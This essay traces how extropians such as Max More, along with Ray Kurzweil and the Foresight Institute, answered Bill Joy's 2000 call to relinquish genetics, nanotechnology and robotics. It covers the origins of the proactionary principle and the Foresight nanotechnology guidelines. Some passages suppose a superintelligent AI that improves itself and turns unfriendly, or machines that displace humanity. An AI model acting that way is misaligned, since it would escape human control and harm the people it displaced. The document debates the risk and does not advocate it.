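# Extropian replies to Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, and the origins of the proactionary principle

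## Who were the extropians, and what did Bill Joy want the world to give up?

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding what to do about new technologies. It puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology, and it counts the benefits lost through a restriction as a harm. Max More, a British-born philosopher, introduced it in 2004. He had co-founded the extropians, a small, mostly American movement that wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of human biology. The argument behind the principle started four years earlier, when Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, proposed that humanity stop developing some technologies.

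### Joy's case for giving things up

Joy was hard to dismiss as a technophobe because he had co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. Karin (2000), the head of an American supercomputing partnership, noted in July that Joy had also co-chaired the committee advising the US president on information technology. Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, in a hotel bar. Kurzweil was predicting that people would turn into robots or fuse with them, and he gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy had thought of such ideas as science fiction. In 1999 a physicist friend told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical, which meant that computers could keep getting faster for another thirty years. Joy thought someone might therefore build an intelligent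 robot by 2030.

Joy's essay, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, dealt with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. His main fear about genetic engineering was that it would let someone make a new plague, whether by accident, in war or as an act of terror. He also feared that a robot species able to copy and improve itself would displace people.

Joy used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he promised cheap goods of almost every kind and cures for most diseases. He also warned that a replicator, a machine able to copy itself, might spread like pollen and consume the living world within days if it was tough enough and fed on ordinary matter. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo problem". No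 such machine existed in 2000, though Joy expected the decisive breakthrough within twenty years.

Joy treated the three fields as a special case because their products could replicate themselves. One that escaped could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large-scale programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would not require large facilities or rare materials, so a small group or a single person could use them with only the right knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

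These are separate claims, and Joy's remedy depends more on the second. Self-replication explains why an accident could be enormous, but it does not show that anyone with a textbook could cause one. If knowledge really is the only scarce ingredient, though, it is the only thing left to control, and Joy's remedy follows.

Joy first considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and the danger might well follow the emigrants. Drexler had suggested a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy answered that it could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. He rejected shields against genetics and robotics with little more than the assertion that these technologies were too powerful to defend against in the time available. This needed a fuller argument, because relinquishment could be the only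 realistic remedy, as he claimed, only if defence was hopeless.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant ending development of the technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds ...". His model was the ban on biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally after concluding that they were hard to invent and easy to copy, and treaties of 1972 and 1993 had extended the ban to other countries and to chemical weapons. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to relinquish, because companies were developing them for sale, whereas governments had built the older weapons in their own laboratories. It was also hard to separate the dangerous uses from the profitable ones. Enforcement would therefore require inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, with a significant loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.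 Scientists would have to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

Joy never listed the technologies he wanted the world to give up. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and he wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, which suggests something narrower than a ban on three whole fields. But he also wrote that people would know what to relinquish only once they had agreed, as a species, on where they were going. A reader could conclude that he wanted to forbid only self-copying machines, or all of nanotechnology. His opponents mostly took him in the broader sense.

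### The extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. More defined the word in similar terms in 1990, and *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) describes the organisation he helped to found as the first explicitly transhumanist one.

He was born Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an artificial intelligence researcher who knew several members, he was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, a company that freezes its clients after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He moved to California for a doctorate and took a new surname to remind himself to keep improving. In 1988 he and a fellow graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published 50 copies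 of the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*. Bell had coined the word as an opposite to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. It stood for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropy Institute later explained that the term was a metaphor and that no such force existed.

An email list followed in 1991, and then the Institute, whose founding date is uncertain. *Extropy Institute* (More, 1998), an information sheet for prospective members, gives 1992, while the Institute's closing letter, *Next Steps* (2006), gives 1990. The earlier document is probably more reliable because it was written closer to the event. The Institute held five conferences, called Extro, between 1994 and 2001, and the third drew 165 people. By 1998 the magazine had produced seventeen printed issues and moved to the web. In 2006 the board declared the Institute's mission essentially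 complete and closed it, naming the proactionary principle as the most useful idea for the future.

Most extropians knew one another only through the email list. Hughes (2002), a policy scholar and transhumanist, cited a poll of the list from early 2002 in his critical survey *The Politics of Transhumanism*. More than 80 per cent of respondents were male, more than half were under thirty, and some 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the poll is only a rough guide, but it agrees with how outsiders saw the group. McClellan (1995) wrote in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, that extropians wanted to live for ever and to privatise the oceans and the air.

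Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer married to More, was president of Extropy Institute by 2004. Greg Burch, a lawyer, monitored the movement's opponents, and the 2001 conference billed him as its "Luddite Tracker", after the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Kurzweil was the main speaker at that conference. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, was a separate body, but it shared speakers and writers with Extropy Institute. According to Extropy Institute's conference records, Drexler gave the 1997 keynote, "How to be Cautious and Conservative", and Christine Peterson of Foresight was on the programme in 1997 and 1999. The nanotechnologists Ralph Merkle and J. Storrs Hall both wrote for *Extropy*.

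Joy was closer to these circles than his later opposition to them suggests. He spoke at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference, in October 1989, and told the audience that they could not do their science and ignore the ethics. His essay relied most on Kurzweil, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Robot* had alarmed him with its forecast that machines would succeed humanity. All three gave keynotes at extropian conferences, Moravec at the first.

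### Why relinquishment struck at the centre

Joy accepted the extropians' forecasts, or enough of them, but drew the opposite conclusion. They therefore could not answer him as they answered most critics, by telling him that he underrated what technology would do.

Joy's call for relinquishment conflicted with *The Extropian Principles*, the movement's statement of belief. More revised the text repeatedly, and the version current when Joy wrote was More (1998). (Hughes's history dates that version to 2000, but the document itself is dated 1998.) More presented the seven principles as a framework open to revision, so they did not quite commit members to a position, but they left little doubt that the movement opposed relinquishment.

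The first principle was perpetual progress. Members were to seek more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, with no final state. More wrote of a perpetual pursuit of knowledge and said no mysteries were sacrosanct. He expected a well-run economy to conserve resources and find substitutes for them, which would prevent "any need for a brake on growth and progress". Two years later, Joy complained that the world was entering the new century with "no brakes".

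Practical optimism, the third principle, was more about how to act than about predicting the future. Max More distinguished it from faith, because someone who trusts God or the state to deliver a better future has no reason to work for it. The practical optimist admits that problems exist, refuses to let them dominate, and looks for solutions instead of protesting against their cause. Members were also expected to support research to keep up the pace of progress. On this view, Joy had found a real problem but responded to it wrongly.

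Three of Joy's points conflicted with what extropians believed or wanted. He wanted limits on knowledge itself, which members were meant to pursue without end under the first extropian principle. He singled out near-immortality as a goal that might not be worth the added risk of extinction, but longer life was what many extropians wanted most, and More had listed the fields Joy wished to restrain as the means to it. Joy's inspections would also need an authority able to compel researchers everywhere. Under their principle of an open society, extropians opposed centralised, coercive control and considered the forcible suppression of bad ideas more dangerous than the ideas themselves.

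In the Principles, More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", provided that it did not stifle advancement. But he gave no test for when to refuse a technology rather than develop it carefully, and he did not say what to do about one whose first serious accident might also be the last. The extropians expected such technologies within a few decades, so they had some need of a test, and Joy's essay made its absence hard to ignore.

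### From the essay to the summit

The extropians produced a rule of their own almost four years after Joy's article, and their main opponents changed during that time.

- April 2000: *Wired* published the essay. By July, Karin reported, Joy had repeated his warning at several Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. More wrote a rebuttal, and the Foresight Institute put forward safety guidelines for nanotechnology in place of a ban.
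- June 2001: At its fifth conference, in San José, California, Extropy Institute announced a "cultural counter-offensive" and named Joy among its opponents. It accused him of wanting to stop altering genes even where that might save a child from cancer. In the essay, at least, he had counted cures for most diseases among the promises of genetic engineering. Vita-More used the occasion to launch the Progress Action Coalition, a campaign group whose targets, as Hughes records, ran from Joy to Greenpeace.
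- By March 2002: President George W. Bush had made Leon Kass, a bioethicist hostile to human enhancement, the chair of his Council on Bioethics. Hughes counted this appointment, along with campaigns against cloning, stem cell research and modified food, among the developments that were alarming transhumanists.
- 2003: More issued a new version of his text. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, now glossed practical optimism as "proaction" and urged individuals and organisations to be "tirelessly proactive".
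- 15 to 29 February 2004: The Institute held the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference with Vita-More in the chair and More, Kurzweil and Peterson among the keynote speakers. The immediate provocation was *Beyond Therapy*, a report by Bush's council. Extropy Institute promised that the meeting would produce a concise response to the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require action against a possible harm before science has established it. The response became the proactionary principle.

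## Why did Max More call relinquishment unworkable and unethical?

The April issue of *Wired* went on sale on Monday 13 March 2000, and the extropians' email list started arguing about Joy's essay the same day. M. E. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, had expected another shallow cover story but found this one "very thoughtful". John Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called it "pretty standard Luddite stuff", remarkable only for its author. The programmer Hal Finney, whom the economist Robin Hanson (2000) quoted in the same thread, objected that the essay was a one-sided polemic and still left the dangers vague. Ken Clements (2000) expected it to be a "watershed event" and was rather pleased, because a well-known engineer was telling the public that molecular nanotechnology was real. Clements did not think anyone could stop the technology, because biology had already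 shown that replicators were possible. He thought this was the most important thing to know in a technical race.

In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a subscriber who had not yet read the essay wanted to know exactly what Joy hoped to prevent. The subscriber wrote that Extropians would oppose a gray goo accident or a plague that killed everyone, but accepted that people might change greatly over the century and perhaps stop being biological. Moravec would not even mind if robots replaced every living human, since he regarded the robots as humanity's "Mind Children". Many people would consider either outcome as bad as extinction.

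On 14 March More (2000) told the list that he had not read the essay either. He belonged to a private *Wired* email group that included Joy, and he offered to pass on members' questions. His own answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), is dated 7 May in its later reprint, and Extropy Institute sent out a press release about it on 18 May.

More objected that relinquishment could not work and that it was "ethically appalling". He also accused Joy of not having done his reading. This was overstated, because Joy had discussed two of Drexler's books and one of Moravec's, and had cited a paper on regulating nanotechnology from the Foresight Institute's website. But Joy had ignored the extropians, and More complained that Extropy Institute had never heard from him before he published. More got a detail wrong when he wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had set off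 Joy's fears. According to Joy, Kurzweil had been talking to the philosopher John Searle.

### Would a ban hold?

More credited Kurzweil with having already made the case that relinquishment could not work. In More's version it runs as follows.

1. Six billion people will not agree to give up technologies that offer them large medical and material benefits as well as military power.
2. Nobody could force them to. Governments failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.
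3. A ban would therefore restrain only people willing to obey it, and the reckless and the malevolent would keep abilities that careful people had given up.
4. Open societies should therefore develop the technologies faster and work on defences, such as ways of decoding and deactivating engineered germs.

Joy would have agreed with much of the first step of More's argument. Joy wrote about what would follow if humanity "could agree, as a species", but More wrote as if Joy had assumed that it could. Joy also told Markoff (2000), a journalist who reported on the essay the day it went on sale, that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. In an April interview, Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said the world was a very long way from any prospect of action. So both men thought agreement unlikely, but they disagreed about whether it was worth working for.

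I think the nuclear precedent is weaker than More made it sound.

By 2000 nuclear weapons had existed for 55 years and only a few governments had them. If the aim is to delay their spread, that is a fair record. A similar record would not be good enough for replicators if a single escape could consume the living world. More is also right that laboratories working with genes or molecules would be harder to find than nuclear plants.

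More never mentioned the precedent Joy cited, the American renunciation of biological weapons. It was awkward for More because he equated unilateral relinquishment with unilateral disarmament, and the American government had disarmed unilaterally to be safer. The later history gives some support to both men. More was right to expect cheating, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. But the cheating did not lead to a biological attack on the countries that had disarmed, though they also had nuclear weapons to deter one. As Joy admitted, the case is a poor guide to technologies that people want to buy.

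The fourth step is the most doubtful. Joy had already told Salon that "let's just go faster" was a fatalist's answer, which is a little unfair to More, who wanted speed for defence. Joy gave a better reply in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (*Wild Duck Review*, 2000), arguing that an attacker has the advantage because "defense has to be perfect". A population would need something like an immune system that could stop every virus, including new ones, which he thought impossible.

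This is a good objection to relying on shields, but it applies to bans as well. If one escaped replicator is enough to end the world, a ban that stops 99 laboratories out of 100 fails just as a shield would. Joy needed a reason to think a ban would be more reliable than a shield, and his best one was that a ban might prevent the dangerous knowledge from being created.

More's plan has a similar problem with knowledge. He wanted open societies to stay ahead, and he did not dispute Joy's premise that knowledge alone would soon be enough to build the weapons. But open societies publish their research. Speeding it up would also let the people More feared use it sooner, unless defenders gained more from each discovery than attackers did, and More gave no argument that they would.

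Joy later moved some way towards More's position. In Reiss (2003), *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, another interview in *Wired*, he said that the technologies would not stop on their own and that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start". *Bill Joy today*, a note on the Foresight Institute's website signed CP, presumably by Christine Peterson, endorsed this. But Joy had not changed his mind about speed. He told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, and asked why everyone was in such a hurry.

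### Pascal's Wager and the price of a ban

More began his ethical case by comparing Joy with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people should bet on God's existence. Pascal reasoned that believers give up little and may gain eternity in heaven, whereas disbelievers gain little and risk eternal damnation. More thought Joy was making a similar bet, in which relinquishment requires little sacrifice and may prevent extinction. In More's view, Joy had made this bet look better than it was by exaggerating what relinquishment would achieve and understating what people would have to give up.

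Neither man wrote the calculation out, but it fits a simple inequality. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody attempts relinquishment, q the probability if governments do attempt it, L the loss in a catastrophe, and B the benefits forgone. Relinquishment is then worth attempting only if

(p − q) × L > B.

Many people distrust Pascal's Wager because an infinite prize can make even a minute probability decisive, but Joy relied on much larger probabilities. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity only "a better than even chance" of coming through.

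The extropians mostly did not dispute p, since they expected the technologies to be as powerful as Joy did. They could hardly argue, as Nathan Myhrvold, a Microsoft executive on leave, did to Markoff, that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightened them. The artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) told the list the following February that Joy's threats were "more or less real" and only his remedies unworkable. More made one exception, for genetic engineering, which he called an insignificant danger beside nanotechnology and runaway AI and declined to discuss. This was a serious gap, because Joy's main fear about genetic engineering was an engineered plague. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, expected that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

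More's main target was the difference between p and q. He put the chance of global relinquishment at "practically zero", but this alone does not refute Joy's argument. If the risk is 30 per cent without a ban and 5 per cent with a ban everyone obeyed, then a one in a hundred chance of everyone obeying lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. (Only the 30 per cent comes from Joy's sources, and the other figures are for illustration.) With six billion lives at stake, that reduction would save 15 million lives on average.

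More therefore needed his stronger claim, that a ban obeyed only by the careful would make catastrophe more likely. On the same figures, q would exceed p if a partial ban raised the risk by slightly more than a quarter of a point. No loss would then be large enough to justify the ban, because a larger L makes the attempt look worse. But a partial ban might also slow the reckless, who depend on published research and on scientists trained elsewhere. If that lowered the risk, the calculation would favour Joy. More asserted without argument that the effect would be harmful, and almost everything in this part of his case depends on that claim.

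More had a stronger case that relinquishment was unethical. Billions of people were ill or hungry, and he thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and implants could help them. Implants were already restoring some people's hearing and sight, and he wrote as though Joy would have taken them away. The strength of this objection depends on what Joy wanted to stop. A ban on all three fields would sacrifice many benefits, whereas a ban on a few self-copying designs might sacrifice very few. Joy told Salon that genetic engineers were "doing really good stuff" and that commercial companies did not worry him much. But he invited the objection by being vague about what to give up, and Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile from October, still found few practical proposals.

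Joy later replied that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine. That may well be true for the world's poorest people, but clean water doesn't help somebody with cancer, and nobody has to choose between the two.

More also counted ageing among the costs. He said that he too worried about human extinction and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called this "serial extinction" and expected later generations to be horrified that people had protested against genetically modified crops but had never marched for research into ageing. The strength of the comparison depends on whether future generations count, which More did not specify. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe and ordinary ageing kill the same people, although the catastrophe kills them sooner. A technology that could end ageing would then be worth a considerable risk, and later transhumanists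 tried to quantify this trade-off. If future generations count as well, extinction is far worse than ageing because it also prevents them from being born.

Joy was less hostile to life extension than More supposed, and told Walker that people might live much longer in the bodies they already had.

### Is survival the highest value?

Near the end of the essay, More changed his argument, calling mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he wrote, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value an unfettered search for knowledge and their own intellectual and emotional progress. Joy had quoted Nietzsche on the dangerousness of the will to truth as a warning, and More replied that Nietzsche liked the danger. He cited Zarathustra, Nietzsche's prophet, who asks how man shall be overcome while cautious people ask how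 man may be preserved. More was probably right about Nietzsche, but Joy's argument didn't depend on the quotation.

More had until now disputed the terms of the inequality, but here he rejected the inequality itself, because he would not let better odds of survival settle the matter. One could try to fit his argument into the inequality by adding knowledge and progress to B, but then More would have to say how much risk of extinction they justify. If they justify any risk, however high, then B is infinite and he has biased the comparison in the way he accused Joy of doing.

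A simpler objection is that extinction would also end the search for knowledge. People may reasonably risk their own lives for something they value more, but this risk would fall on everyone, including people who wanted no part in it. More could have answered that a ban also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. That is fair, but it relies on comparing harms, and he had just said that survival should not decide the question.

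The press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000) said that relinquishment was unethical and would not promote survival. It quoted More on power shifting into dangerous hands and on "complicity in the face of entropy and death", but did not mention that he would have opposed relinquishment even if it made humanity safer.

### Merging with the machines

More's position on artificial intelligence was closer to Joy's than his tone suggested. He accepted that a superintelligent machine might improve itself explosively and turn out unfriendly, and he wanted people to think harder about how to limit it. He also noted that this danger had received less attention than the dangers of nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed further away with each advance.

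More's answer was "embrace and extend", a business strategy he attributed to Microsoft and Cisco, which absorbed disruptive innovations instead of trying to suppress them. People would connect themselves to computers, sensors and displays, and would build the new machines into their organisations. He took the idea largely from Kurzweil, who expected people to augment themselves gradually, whereas Moravec expected separate machines to leave people behind. More thought that the faster people absorbed each advance, the smaller the risk of a runaway, because there would be no "us" for the machines to oppose.

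Merging with machines works only if augmented people can keep up with machines that have no biological part to slow them down, and More gave no reason to expect that. His own objection to relinquishment also applies to merging. Some developers would build independent machines whatever everyone else did, so merging would have to be almost as universal as a ban to remove the danger. He proposed preventive measures against rogue AIs as a second line of defence but did not describe them.

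Joy doubted that anything human would survive the merger. If people created silicon life and let it evolve, he told Walker, "it won't be human for long". This would not have troubled the subscriber who had asked in March what Joy meant by the end of humanity, or More, who saw overcoming present human limits as an achievement. Joy counted the replacement of human beings as part of the catastrophe, whereas extropians did so only if whatever replaced them was mindless or hostile. Moravec was more permissive still.

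Joy also refused to treat such a succession as natural evolution. He told Salon that human evolution had become cultural and that societies often choose to protect the weak, for example by keeping safety nets even though businesses would be more efficient without them. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks people ought to accept their replacement because it is natural, but it does not answer Clements, who thought people would be unable to prevent it.

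### The argument More put off

More also objected that relinquishment would in practice produce authoritarian control and still fail. He left this objection for a separate response, and it is unclear whether he ever published one. He made part of the argument in the essay, where he wrote that attempts to limit knowledge had historically meant burning books, forbidding people to read dangerous ideas and putting science under state control, and that coercion would turn Joy's utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

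Joy's own proposals gave More plenty to criticize. Besides proposing inspections in his essay, Joy told Salon in April that society would have to restrict people's actions, the information itself or the tools. He suggested secret patents, which would let a company study a dangerous virus and own the results without publishing them, but admitted that this sounded like Kafka.

By 2003 Joy had turned against central control. He told Reiss that schemes such as Total Information Awareness, an American surveillance programme, did not work, and that scientists should police themselves, perhaps with an oath. Self-policing threatens liberty much less, but the reckless developers in More's argument would ignore it. Inspections might catch some of them, but would restrict freedom in the way More feared. Joy does not seem to have solved this problem. He had drafted a book of remedies but was holding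 it back because the remedies did not satisfy him.

Joy had an argument that reversed More's worry. Frightened people might accept a police state in return for protection from terrorists, so keeping civil liberties might require giving up some of the power of high technology. More had assumed that open societies could develop these technologies and stay open. If almost anyone could make a plague, a government would have strong reasons to watch almost everyone, and More needed to explain how it would avoid doing so.

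### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil published his rebuttal in the magazine *Interactive Week* on 23 October 2000, although More had already drawn on his arguments in May. Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics who thought the technologies impossible. He also agreed with More that broad relinquishment would abandon the sick and drive research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. He argued that nanotechnology was the outcome of a general trend towards smaller components, which many groups were pursuing for different reasons, so no one could cancel it as a single project.

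He used the computer virus as his test case for defence, as a self-replicating program that people had learned to live with. He put the damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, without giving a source. He accepted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone but thought this strengthened his point, because people release things that aren't deadly more readily and respond to them less seriously.

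Joy had used the same example in May for the opposite purpose. The Harvard Crimson reported his warning that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" as easily as the "I Love You" virus, which had just disrupted computers around the world. His use of the example is more convincing. Antivirus software improves because engineers study successful attacks and users then repair their machines, but nobody could learn this way from an attack that killed everyone.

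Kurzweil differed most from More in how much control he would accept. More allowed that "fine-grained" relinquishment, or giving up particular dangerous designs, could reduce accidents among people willing to adopt it, but he wanted it to be voluntary. Kurzweil made it a professional duty and added regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, though he admitted that this would strain the right to privacy. He said his disagreement with Joy was about the "granularity" of relinquishment. His examples of fine-grained relinquishment were a ban on machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment, which he took from guidelines proposed by the Foresight Institute, and a ban on replicators that carried their own copying instructions.

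## What did the Foresight Institute propose instead of a ban on nanotechnology?

Kurzweil took an example of fine-grained relinquishment from the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, a set of safety rules for people who might one day build molecular machines. The Foresight Institute published the guidelines on 14 June 2000, three months after Joy's essay went on sale, but had begun work on them more than a year before the essay came out.

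Twelve people drafted the first version of the guidelines during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999. Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation, sponsored the workshop. Drexler, Merkle and Peterson took part, as did the extropian Greg Burch. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the foundation, led most of the later revisions. Jacobstein (2006) recalled in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that the participants were still debating whether the guidelines were ready for wide publication when Joy's article came out.

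In May 2000 Jacobstein led a discussion of version 3.6, and Foresight invited Joy to it. Joy made several suggestions that Jacobstein called constructive, including that developers should have to carry insurance. The discussion probably took place at Foresight's gathering in Palo Alto from 19 to 21 May. In *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, Grigg (2000) forwarded the extropians' list an announcement that named Joy among those coming, and Joy appears in the photographs in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). If so, Foresight was asking Joy's advice within days of Extropy Institute's press release against him.

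Jacobstein adopted the insurance idea in a weaker form. Version 3.7 of the Guidelines, the one Foresight published, proposed discounts for developers who certified that they followed the rules, and mentioned compulsory insurance only as a possible later step. Insurers would have a financial reason to check developers' precautions, which a voluntary code alone would not give anyone. But insurance would be no use after a disaster that left nobody to make a claim. The meeting had not won Joy over, either. The day after the Guidelines appeared, *Nature* ran an article in which he called Drexler "naive" about the dangers, as Foresight noted on its news page.

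### How would the safeguards work?

The central rule in version 3.7, which Kurzweil borrowed, prohibited replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Following the rule would prevent gray goo, but the rule itself didn't specify how to comply. Version 3.7 also suggested several ways to meet it, or to limit the damage if a developer failed.

- Designers could make a replicator depend completely on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, which the drafters called an artificial "vitamin". A machine that escaped from a laboratory would run out of it and stop multiplying.
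- A replicator could take its instructions from outside. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a central computer that holds the plans and broadcasts each step to many simple constructors, much as a cell's nucleus sends messages to the ribosomes that make its proteins. A constructor that drifted out of range would do nothing, because it would have no plans of its own. Drexler's 1986 design had carried a complete set.
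- If a machine did carry its own blueprint, designers would encrypt it so that any copying error scrambled the whole. This guards against evolution. A bacterium with a small mutation often still works, and occasionally works better, so natural selection can favour it. A machine with a scrambled blueprint could not build a working copy, and the error would go no further.
- Termination dates would stop machines that their owners had lost or forgotten. Every copy would have to inherit the same date, since a lifespan that restarted with each copy would not stop a growing population.
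- Audit trails would record what a replicating system had made. They would not stop an escape, but they would prevent one from being untraceable, and so help a court to decide who was liable.

An attacker who designed a replicator from scratch could leave out all of these safeguards. They would be more effective against a thief, who would have to supply the vitamin, imitate the broadcast signal or break the encryption before using a stolen compliant machine for something else. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found encryption as a defence against hijacking the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, though he thought the document as a whole might be "a bit too cautious".

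The drafters were fairly open that they aimed to cover most of the risks of normal use and to reduce the risks of abuse as far as possible. That division was sensible for engineers, but it only partly answered Joy, who worried at least as much about a small group that wanted to cause a disaster as about the risks of normal use.

### One laboratory in ten thousand

The drafters granted that a perfectly effective general ban could in theory avoid the risks, but argued that one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Merkle, who had helped to revise the text, used the same figures in an interview with *Ubiquity*, a computing magazine. According to the excerpt in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all".

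Suppose that 10,000 laboratories could work on dangerous replicators. A ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would stop 9,999 of them and miss one. If that one is certain to build and release a replicator, and nobody can stop it, then the ban has not prevented the disaster. But suppose that each laboratory independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing so within ten years. Without a ban, a release somewhere is almost certain, at about 99.995 per cent. With the leaky ban, the chance is 0.1 per cent. (These odds are only for illustration.)

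The example slightly overstates the ban's benefit, because a laboratory that defied the law would not be typical. It might be unusually reckless or have government backing. But even if such a laboratory had a 50% chance of success, the ban would halve the risk of a release. Merkle's claim that an imperfect ban achieves nothing is therefore wrong as it stands and needs further premises.

His argument assumes that one evader is enough. This is plausible for a replicator that could spread across the world, but much less so for most other weapons a molecular factory might make, where the number of attackers matters. His argument also assumes that the ban would not slow the evader down, which is as doubtful here as in More's case against a partial ban. A delay might be worthwhile even if the evader eventually succeeded.

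The most important premise, which More had also left unsupported, is that defenders gain more from open research than attackers do. Outlaw laboratories would exist with or without a ban, so a ban can make the world more dangerous only by stopping people who would have protected everyone else. Freitas and Merkle came close to saying this in 2004, when they based their case on the premises that attempts to block the research will fail and will mostly hold back defensive work by responsible groups.

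Their evidence for a workable defence was thin. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who had reviewed the Guidelines, had concluded in 2000 that countermeasures against replicators should be feasible but would take significant effort. Merkle made a similar case in an engineering magazine article excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*. He expected surveillance systems to detect an arms build-up and replicating factories to produce defences in huge quantities. But the factories could also mass-produce weapons, and the attacker would choose when to start. Joy replied to Freitas that a shield against replicators looked too dangerous to deploy.

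Freitas and Merkle quote a historical example from Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who had been at Monterey. He wrote that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles eventually fell on London. This illustrates how a country can lose its lead by restricting research, but it is a poor example of research producing a defence, because nobody could intercept a V-2 rocket in flight, and British rockets would not have changed that.

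### Do the Guidelines leak too?

A laboratory willing to break a law would be unlikely to obey a voluntary code. If 9,999 laboratories followed the Guidelines and one did not, that one would be as free as under the ban, and it could also read what the others published.

The best reply is that the Guidelines could be useful even if the outlaw ignored them. The other 9,999 laboratories would keep working, with fewer accidents, and could learn what the outlaw might build, watch for it and prepare a response. Fewer people would also have a reason to cheat than under a ban, because the code lets them sell their products. This reply is good for accidents, because each laboratory that adopts a safe design removes some risk whatever the others do. For deliberate attacks, it again depends on whether defence is possible. If the attacker has the advantage, as Joy believed, a single outlaw is enough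 to make the code fail, as it would a ban.

People in Foresight's circle also wanted some bans. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves in the wild. Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote in 2004 that the construction of dangerous self-replicating nanomachines "can and should be prohibited". Freitas and Merkle agreed, and wanted national and international sanctions.

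Such a prohibition would be useless unless it was perfect, by the standard Merkle had set in his interview. He and Freitas reasonably answered that it should be combined with monitoring and with defences prepared in advance. Honest developers would also lose little, because they did not need free-living replicators. But they thereby concede that an imperfect ban can be worth having if it does little harm. The dispute with Joy is then about how much to ban, as Kurzweil had said, and the argument about the 0.01 per cent cannot settle that.

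### A precedent from biology, but no treaty

The drafters modelled their approach on the rules for recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines. The drafters were impressed that privately funded researchers kept voluntarily submitting their plans for review. The drafters also thought the rules had worked, and the NIH had gradually relaxed them.

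Lewis (2009), who maintained Foresight's website, thought the comparison with biology in 1975 was poor. Biologists then had a working technique and needed to show they could use it safely, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was a proposal that most scientists doubted and was probably decades away. No current research depended on having rules about escaped machines. The doubts were already public in 2000, when the Foresight Institute reported that the chemist Richard Smalley had called Drexler's vision "the silly side of nanotechnology".

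One could answer that rules are easier to agree on before anybody has money at stake. A more serious limit of the precedent is that it concerns scientists with reputations and grants to protect, who are the people most likely to follow a code anyway. In Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), James Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, proposed a way to give the code some force. Funding agencies, even military ones, would demand a pledge to follow it before they paid for advanced work. Zyvex, which employed Merkle and Freitas, was the first company to support the Guidelines.

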